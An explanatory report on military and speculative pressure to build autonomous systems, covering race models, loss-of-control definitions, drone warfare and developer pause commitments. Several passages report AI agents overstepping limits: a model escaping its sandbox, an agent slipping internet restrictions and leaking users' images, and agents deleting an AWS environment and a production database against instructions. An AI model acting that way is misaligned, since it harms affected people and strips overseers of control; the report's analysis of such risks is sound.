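# Military and speculative pressure to build autonomous systems that escape human control

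## What is the concern, and what do its terms mean?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Missile-defence batteries, share-trading programs and AI agents (programs that use an AI model to plan and act through software tools over many steps) fit this definition to some degree. Armed forces want such systems because a weapon that needs an operator's approval may fire too late. Traders and investors also want speed, and sometimes want autonomy because it attracts buyers. The concern is that both groups will deploy systems whose behaviour nobody designed or can reliably stop.

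It breaks into four claims, and different evidence bears on each:

1. Competition rewards removing people from decisions. If so, armies and firms that keep a person in the decision should lose, or expect to lose, to rivals that do not.
2. The systems that come out of this competition behave in ways nobody specified. Accident reports and trading records can show whether they do, and how often.
3. Some of that behaviour is destructive. Unplanned behaviour may be harmless or even useful, so someone has to count the damage.
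4. People cannot stop it in time. Here the comparison is between how fast the harm spreads and how long a person needs to notice it, understand it and act.

The concern requires four conditions together: military or speculative demand for autonomous systems, behavior their makers did not expect, danger to people, and difficulty stopping the systems. A system can surprise its makers without hurting anyone, and a dangerous system is a much smaller problem if an operator can switch it off within a second than if it runs for an hour. Evidence of military demand is the easiest to find. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2, 2026 that the Pentagon was pressing ahead with a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. This suggests that the military wants autonomous weapons,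 but it is not evidence of how those weapons will behave.

### Omohundro's argument

In the journal paper *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro combines military and economic pressure in one argument, which runs roughly as follows. Involving a person in decisions slows a machine's novel actions to human speed. The faster side has the advantage in a contest, so traders, missile-defence crews and cyber defenders all have reason to remove the person from the decision. Cheap copying adds to the pressure, because an owner can keep duplicating a program that needs no staff as long as the copies make money. The designer of such a system must then decide how it weighs outcomes against each other, and a careful designer will build it to maximise expected utility, the average desirability of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Omohundro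 contends that a powerful enough maximiser will tend to protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal, and that present-day software has too many bugs and security holes to withstand one. He therefore argues that developers should start with limited systems whose safety they can prove.

His example of the design problem is Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence. An interception uses two missiles at $50,000 each, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. The controller therefore has to compare expected costs. If a rocket has probability *p* of hitting something worth *L*, and an interception works with probability *q*, then firing pays when *p* × *q* × *L* is more than $100,000. With a 2% chance of hitting a $10 million building and a 90% success rate, the expected saving is $180,000, so the battery should fire. Nobody could do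 these calculations by hand for twenty rockets at once, so the designer has the machine do them.

Some steps in Omohundro's argument have more support than others. He could point to systems already in use as evidence of the pressure towards speed, but the step from maximising to self-protection was theoretical, and he illustrated it with an imaginary chess robot. The robot has exactly the goal its designer wrote, and the harm comes from the means it finds to achieve that goal. The argument therefore does not require the machine to develop a new purpose, but it can fail if real systems turn out to be poor maximisers.

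### Who counts as a speculator

Speculative pressure comes from people who expect to profit from price movements or from an asset's future value. Omohundro wrote about economic pressure, which is broader and includes pressures that involve no speculation, such as a warehouse owner's need to cut the wage bill by installing robots.

High-frequency trading is the clearest example of the pressure toward autonomy. Profit depends on reacting within fractions of a second, and a person's approval would take longer than the opportunity lasts. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems are imminent*, called it the most time-sensitive application in the economy at the time.

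Speculators also buy tokens, or tradable digital assets, tied to AI agents. The price of such a token moves with interest in a particular agent or the network it runs on. Speed matters less to these buyers, but autonomy is part of what the token offers, so a human supervisor can look like a defect in the product. Interest in self-running ventures predates today's agents. *The Impact of AI and Robotics* (2014), a set of talk slides from Self-Aware Systems, recorded $12 million in the first week for Ethereum, a blockchain on which programs can hold and spend money. Omohundro's *AIBrain Talk* (2016) recounted how the first "Decentralized Autonomous Organization" lost $56 million that year because of a bug in its code.

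Investors in AI companies are less directly involved. They buy a stake in a developer and gain if its market value rises. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2014) lists Amazon's $775 million purchase of the robot maker Kiva and Google's $500 million purchase of the AI laboratory DeepMind under the heading "Recent Investments". These purchases are weak evidence of speculation because both buyers wanted the technology for their own use. The $40 million invested in the start-up Vicarious is better evidence.

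### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomy describe a person as in, on or out of a "loop" of decision and action. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can only watch and veto, and a human out of the loop has no part in the decision.

The Patriot, an air-defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984, can illustrate each position. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the radar finds and classifies an object and the computer supports the engagement, but nothing fires until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator halts it. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) lecture slides call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception. If the operator does nothing, whether through doubt, fatigue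 or a missed signal, a system with a human on the loop fires and one with a human in the loop does not.

The Patriot missile system has no official mode with the human out of the loop. In Hawley's experience, though, an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and commanders then ordered launchers to standby to allow a second look before any engagement. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F-18, although none of the people at the consoles had decided to shoot at an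 aircraft.

Human Rights Watch made the same allowance in its 2012 definitions, which count a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. The Pentagon's directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), instead defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, even if an operator can override it. A Patriot in automatic mode would therefore qualify even with a fully alert crew. This can cause misunderstandings when some people use the term only for unsupervised weapons and others include weapons whose supervisors need not approve each attack. Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that US policy does not require a human in the loop.

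An inspector cannot always tell from a weapon's hardware how autonomous it is. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the arms company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole attack with an operator only supervising, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive described a practice in which the operator makes the final decision. A change of orders could remove the operator from that decision without any change to the drone.

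### Emergent behaviour, faults and misuse

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified and that arises from a system's parts, training or interactions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes two Amazon booksellers who each used a program to reset their prices. When both programs were pricing the same book, their interaction drove its price above $23 million.

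Very simple rules can produce this behaviour. Suppose one program always sets its price at 0.99 times its rival's, to undercut it, and the other always sets its price at 1.25 times the first one's. Each full round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or 1.2375, and a $50 book passes $23 million in the 62nd round. Neither program need contain an error, and either rule would be tolerable against a rival with a fixed price, because the runaway increase comes from the interaction between the two rules. The episode was close to harmless, since the main consequence was that nobody could sell the book.

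A plain fault is different because some part has failed to do its job, and an engineer can identify it. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) lists the Ariane 5 rocket explosion of June 1996 among its examples of software disasters. The rocket's software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, the number did not fit, and the failure cost $500 million. Correcting the conversion prevents that particular accident from recurring. Misuse requires somebody who wants the harmful result. Omohundro distinguishes bugs, which are unintended, from security breaches, which active attackers cause.

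Real incidents often have more than one kind of cause. In the $56 million loss of 2016, an attacker exploited a bug. In the F-18 case, the radar malfunctioned and produced a false track, but the shot also depended on a standby order, an automatic mode and a director who was not thinking of that mode.

Machine learning blurs the boundary further. Programmers can check a pricing program's conduct against the rules they wrote, but a trained model learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no written rule that a strange action violates. Chin and colleagues cite Kiro, an AI agent that in December 2025 deleted and rewrote an Amazon Web Services environment, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. One could call the deletion emergent, because nobody had asked for it, or attribute it to a fault in the permissions that allowed it. Both descriptions seem fair, but the first leads to retraining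 the model and the second to taking away its access.

### Loss of control, brief and permanent

Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer reliably predict, correct or stop it. Chin and colleagues say that writers who use the phrase seldom define control, and they define it as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Outcomes that are certain to happen anyway, such as the sunrise, do not count as goals.

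On their account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set and revise goals. They need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need what cyberneticists call requisite variety, which means enough capacity to respond to whatever happens in their surroundings. For example, a defence that can shoot down any one missile may still fail against a thousand at once. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit those of the whole.

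This definition is useful because it covers more than whether a machine can be switched off. A crew under missile attack may have a working off-switch, but using it would leave the city the machine was meant to protect undefended. However, the definition is so broad that it also covers a drunk driver and a deadlocked parliament. The narrower meaning is easier to apply when judging whether a weapon or a trading program has escaped its operators.

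Control can also be regained. In Chin and colleagues' example, a truck driver who skids on a wet road may recover and arrive safely, or may have a fatal crash. Official definitions differ on whether a temporary loss of control counts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include a lapse of a few minutes. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applies both definitions to a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions. The incident meets the European definition but falls well short of the Safety Report's.

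Stix and colleagues propose replacing the single term "loss of control" with three degrees. A deviation causes some harm, which they cap at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the standard example is human extinction. The literature behind the scale is thin. Stix and colleagues extracted 40 scenarios from 130 works. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in extinction.

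The method also has a weakness, which the paper acknowledges. Its graph was meant to plot severity against persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but it uses the same economic estimate for both, so it cannot separate a short, expensive accident from a long, cheap one. This matters for weapons and markets, where a system may be back under control before anyone has worked out what happened. The lapse that destroyed the F-18 and killed its pilot was over almost as soon as it began.

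## Why would rivals deploy systems they do not fully trust?

A commander or an executive who distrusts a system may still deploy it if waiting would let a rival get there first. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put this reasoning into a small mathematical model. They built it for the race to create the first powerful AI, but thought it could apply to other technology races in which being first brings a large advantage. The race for trading speed and the drone competition in Ukraine are both somewhat like this.

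### The race model

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability, *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

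A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it does not mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The range μ reflects how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, the teams are probably far apart in ability, so skimping on precautions gains a team little. If μ is small, a slight cut in safety can decide the race.

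Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, consider one team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has.
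- A win is worth *s* to it on average, and a rival's win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), so taking the win from a rival gains it *s* × *e*. The expected gain is ε × *s* × *e*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

At equilibrium no team can do better by changing its safety level, so the gain must equal the loss. This gives

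*s* = μ/(*n* × *e*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams simply take every precaution. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With μ = 1, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five bitter rivals each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Two rivals with *e* = 0.5 choose complete safety. Adding rivals increases the risk because each team becomes less likely to win if it stays safe, so it has less to lose by cutting safety, while the gain from a small cut stays the same.

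Much therefore depends on enmity (*e*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they could not accept lagging behind a rival. Such officials would have a high *e*, although this is a prediction about a future race, not a measurement of any government. Rivals may be able to lower *e*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to AI firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profit. A firm has less to fear from a rival's victory if the rival must share the profit.

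### Why more information can raise the danger

One might expect teams to behave more sensibly if they knew where they stood. In the model they take more risk.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*n* × *e* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. For two bitter rivals this is *x*/2. With μ = 1, the most capable team possible chooses 0.5, the same level that every team would choose if it did not know its own capability. Every weaker team knows it is weaker and takes more risk by choosing a lower level.

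If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if *s* × *e* is at most Δ, which means the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without losing its lead. As the gap narrows, the leader has to accept less safety. Two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 are on average a third apart, so if they are bitter rivals (*e* = 1), average safety is one third and the chance of disaster is two thirds.

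The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Information raises the risk most in the last row, where rivals without it would have been perfectly safe. It makes little difference among five bitter rivals, because they already take such large risks without it. Which of the two informed cases is riskier also depends on enmity and μ, so the result does not give a simple rule about secrecy.

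### When safety helps a team win

In the model, every precaution is a disadvantage. But customers may prefer careful developers to those whose products misbehave. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this possibility. Its teams share a market in proportion to their speed. Unsafe teams are faster, but in each round an unsafe team may be found out and earn nothing.

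If unsafe work is twice as fast, a careless team competing against a careful one takes two thirds of the market, instead of the half it would have taken by being careful. Based on that round's income alone, and ignoring the cost of precautions, carelessness is more profitable only while the chance of exposure is below a quarter. Inspectors and journalists can therefore change the outcome by raising that chance, without directly slowing anyone down. This works less well where buyers cannot see the danger, or where one early win decides the race.

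Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that safety has a large commercial benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy responsible practices because those practices attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Amodei has a stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that employees can see and care about.

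Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to exert this influence, which induces others to race. Amodei concedes part of this. The strategy works better for the leading company, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Whether the strategy lowers the total risk depends on which effect is larger, and recruitment stories don't show which is.

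### Agreements that rivals can check

Armstrong and colleagues analysed a single race in which the teams make no agreement, though they suggested that teams could build trust, merge, or agree to move away from the equilibrium. In a longer contest, the threat of retaliation might sustain such an agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives an exact condition under which it does.

A simple version of the argument shows why monitoring matters. Suppose each side gets 3 a month if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a side that cheats on a restrained rival gets 5 a month until the rival notices and starts racing too. If the rival notices after a month, the cheater gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later month, so restraint holds as long as each side values next month at least half as much as this one. If discovery takes six months, each side must value next month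 at least 89% as much as this one. The threat of retaliation does not deter a side that can win outright before its rival notices.

Information shows a team how close its rival is, but it also exposes cheating, an effect the one-shot model leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that others could verify its commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. These evaluators could check whether a company follows its safety rules without telling rivals exactly how far ahead the company is.

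Rivals may not always need enforcement to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race or observe a moratorium. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, so *W* represents the enmity between them. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster in the paper's main case. If the two are evenly matched and both hold back, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. A country that broke the moratorium and was certain to win would expect only 0.85, counting a disaster as zero. Holding back is therefore better whenever *W* is below 0.3, even without a treaty. If racing carried a 50% risk, holding back would be better for any *W* below 1. The decision to race therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each government believes the technology to be, and the two may disagree.

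Gan uses a model of three AI developers to estimate how much a common rule would reduce the danger of racing. In the model, each developer divides its computing power between customers, safety and research into stronger AI. The danger at any moment rises with the AI's capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Racing developers go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds all three extends this period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%. If only one developer slows to the agreed pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost.

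These numbers come from a scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The conclusion that the contest for a commercial prize drives most of the haste has a further weakness. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then worked out how strong the contest must be to explain that choice. At that pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A developer that was merely impatient and ignored the danger to others would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075. The contest must account for the difference because the model includes no other possible cause. The comparison between restraint by one developer and restraint by all is probably more informative, since it depends less on why the developers began racing.

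Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings at once. This is compatible with the earlier result that teams hurry when they know a rival is close, because sharing the findings themselves leaves nobody with a lead to defend. In practice, companies release some work late and keep some private.

### When the danger falls on the developer

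In the original model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but an unsafe system might ruin only its owner and leave a careful rival to win the prize. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that unsafe developers save money and move faster but bear the risk alone. A team then has a selfish reason to be careful and can hope that a reckless rival will drop out.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game to compare people with language models. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development for an average of nine rounds. The unsafe choice pays 1.4 more in every round, whatever the other company does, so a company that is always unsafe can expect to earn 12.6 more over the race. Its only drawback is a private risk that grows with each unsafe choice. The language models tended towards extreme policies, while people's choices varied more. This difference would matter if companies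 began to leave competitive decisions to such models.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports part of the assumption. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) adds that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September, which the company said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This followed several security incidents. In one, an AI agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, and users' images leaked as a result. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

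The owner did lose training time because of its unsafe systems. But the people whose images leaked and the government agencies had no stake in the race, so a developer that counts only its own losses would still take too much risk. Armed forces have a similar but stronger reason for caution when a weapon endangers their own side, as the Patriot commanders did after the loss of the Tornado. They would be under less pressure to hold back if a weapon endangered only foreign civilians.

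### Anthropic's pause commitment

The clearest case of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of competition is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the stronger safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each higher level of capability, and that it included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general requirement to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety measures.

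Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

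As well as competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed the revision on a political climate hostile to regulation and on tests that could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It said that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for more capable models. The announcement does not mention pressure from investors. It says that the company had put its existing safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and the policy states that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the commitment before competition had made it too costly, because it expected that to happen. This is still evidence that rivalry erodes restraint, although a company has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals for a decision that also suits it.

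The policy that replaced the commitment is much like the leader's behaviour in the race model. Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models for as long as safety requires if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leader in the model follows the same rule when it uses its lead, Δ, for safety. Anthropic also promises delays if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks, and it must then match or exceed their precautions. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals. Under the policy, Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it is not required to pause.

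### Developers that held back

Nine months after the revision, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from a very large body of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

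This counts against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no competitor can risk waiting. It is less of a problem for the model, in which rivals usually take some precautions but too few. The size of the sacrifice therefore matters. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue, though Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. Another measure looked more effective. Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Lifland expected that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

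*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One price rise is thin evidence, since buyers may have valued the caution or taken the delay as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful. But it does show that speculative pressure need not push a company towards faster release.

OpenAI's leaders have also argued for a slower pace. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that in September Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks but said it would be worth it. Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as confidence in safety grew. As 凤凰网 reports, they wanted common standards partly so that cautious companies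 would not fall behind. Companies that ask for a rule binding their competitors are behaving as if they believe the race argument. They may also be asking for something they do not expect to get. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* casts doubt on whether all the leading developers will easily agree on a method. OpenAI suggested setting the limit by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this measure is hard to compare between companies.

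## What pushes armed forces to take people out of the decision?

Some weapons have to act before an operator could approve each shot. Others lose contact with their operators, or are too numerous for the available crews to steer. A weapon that must fire within seconds may have to decide for itself, but a better link or more crews can sometimes solve the other two problems.

### Seconds to decide

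Israel's Home Front Command gives people in Ashkelon, a city just north of Gaza, about 30 seconds to reach shelter from a rocket. If twenty rockets arrive together, a crew that judged them one after another would have 1.5 seconds for each, and less in practice because the interceptor also needs time to fly. So the crew can do little more than supervise.

Omohundro thought in 2013 that the pressure towards autonomy was strongest in war, and cyberattacks have become faster since. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out that AI agents can find a weakness, write the code to exploit it and break in with very little human help, which could shorten an operation from weeks to hours. A defender who takes a day to approve each countermeasure may then be too late. But cyber defenders can often reverse a program's mistakes, for example by reconnecting a server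 it wrongly disconnected, which is impossible after an airliner has been shot down.

Speed is a much weaker reason for autonomy in a planned attack. An army that wants to destroy a bridge usually has time for an officer to look at the target.

### Jamming, crews and cheap drones

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its video and steers by radio. Jamming often breaks the radio link near the target. A drone that can recognise and follow the target its pilot chose can finish the attack without the link.

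Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, a unit needs on average 6.7 drones for each hit. At 75%, it needs 1.3. If a drone costs *D* and the guidance adds *m*, guidance makes each hit cheaper when

(*D* + *m*)/0.75 < *D*/0.15

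or whenever *m* is less than four times *D*. An army could therefore pay up to $2,000 to add guidance to a $500 drone. Bondar's figures are estimates and not the results of a controlled trial, but even if guidance only doubled the success rate to 30%, it would be worth up to $500.

Armies can also counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and is immune to radio jamming. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but a person steers throughout the flight.

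A shortage of pilots is harder to solve if a person must approve every attack. Suppose one person supervises ten drones that find their own targets, and all ten send requests to attack within the same minute. The supervisor has six seconds for each request. The army needs nine fewer pilots and still has a human in the loop, but that person can barely check what the drones have found.

Cheap drones make the shortage worse, because an army can buy more of them than it can steer. On June 1, 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 small drones smuggled into Russia on lorries. American officials estimated the drones destroyed about ten warplanes. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used a corresponding number of operators. The attack showed that cheap drones can destroy very expensive aircraft without choosing their own targets, but that this takes many people. Defenders who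 shoot down cheap rockets with expensive missiles, as Israel does with Iron Dome, have reason to look for cheap interceptors, which also need either pilots or autonomy.

### The forecasts and the weapons of 2026

Omohundro cited two American military documents to support his prediction. A 2010 Air Force report predicted that by 2030 humans would be the weakest link in a wide array of systems. A 2011 Defense Department report on ground robots gave "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one. Omohundro expected "very powerful autonomous systems" within a decade or so, by around 2023.

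The forecasts were right about the direction but, so far, too confident that people would be removed. Fox News reported that during the 2026 conflict with Iran, the US military confirmed it was using advanced AI tools and said humans made the final decisions. This is the military's own account, and it does not show how carefully anyone considered each decision. Those people may well have been the slowest part of the system, as the Air Force predicted, but commanders had kept them. The armed ground robots that Ukraine began to send into combat in 2024 had remote operators, so they fell well short of the ultimate goal of 2011.

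Omohundro also expected autonomy to come with rapidly growing computer power, but much of the autonomy on the battlefield needs very little. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, report that Ukraine is deploying, at scale, models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which are roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. The danger with a model that picks out vehicles in a video is that it picks the wrong one. Omohundro's argument about self-protecting machines hardly applies to such a model, because it cannot plan or gather resources.

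### Ukraine and Russia

Reports from the war often use "AI drone" for machines that differ in who makes the decision. Most of the small drones the war is known for are remotely piloted, so a person finds the target and steers the drone into it. In a partly autonomous attack, a person chooses the target and software flies the last stretch. A fully autonomous drone searches an area, selects a target and attacks it with nobody involved.

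Evidence for fully autonomous attacks is the hardest to obtain. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, and that it carried a Jetson Orin computer like those in Ukraine's own drones. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, and an operator may still choose the targets for a drone that can select its own. Investigators can learn from wreckage what the computer was able to do, but often not whether the operator or the computer chose the target on a particular flight.

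Both sides have strong reasons to move further along this scale. Dasdan cites the drone war as an example of competition overriding restraint, because both armies rapidly increased drone production and use while diplomats discussed limits on such weapons. In March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to outside developers for training AI models. Recognition software improves by learning from real examples, and pictures of camouflaged vehicles in smoke and mud are very hard to produce in peacetime. The decision gives foreign developers a reason to work with Ukraine and means lessons from this war will shape weapons elsewhere. Kempkey and colleagues describe a similar exchange of battlefield knowledge among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

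### American and Chinese programmes

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. By the deadline the Pentagon had received hundreds. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 was the first with a separate line for autonomy, at $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, including remotely operated ones, so less than the total was for machines that make their own decisions. In December 2026 the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which suggests that its ambitions have since grown, although Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, still applies.

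China publishes no comparable figure. Its September 2025 military parade included uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines, but a parade cannot show how much these machines do by themselves. A dataset called Zhousidun gives a better clue to the software. Gupta and Reddie say it is Chinese in origin and made for training a program to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A weapon with such a program could aim at the parts a ship needs to defend itself, so a small warhead might disable a very expensive ship. Although the dataset does not prove that China has fielded such a weapon, it suggests that American limits on exports of advanced chips will do little to prevent one, since the program would not need those chips.

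### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government punished Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, for refusing to drop a limit on autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

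In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but wanted assurances on the remaining two, which covered fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on improving their reliability. He objected to surveillance because the government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's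 life.

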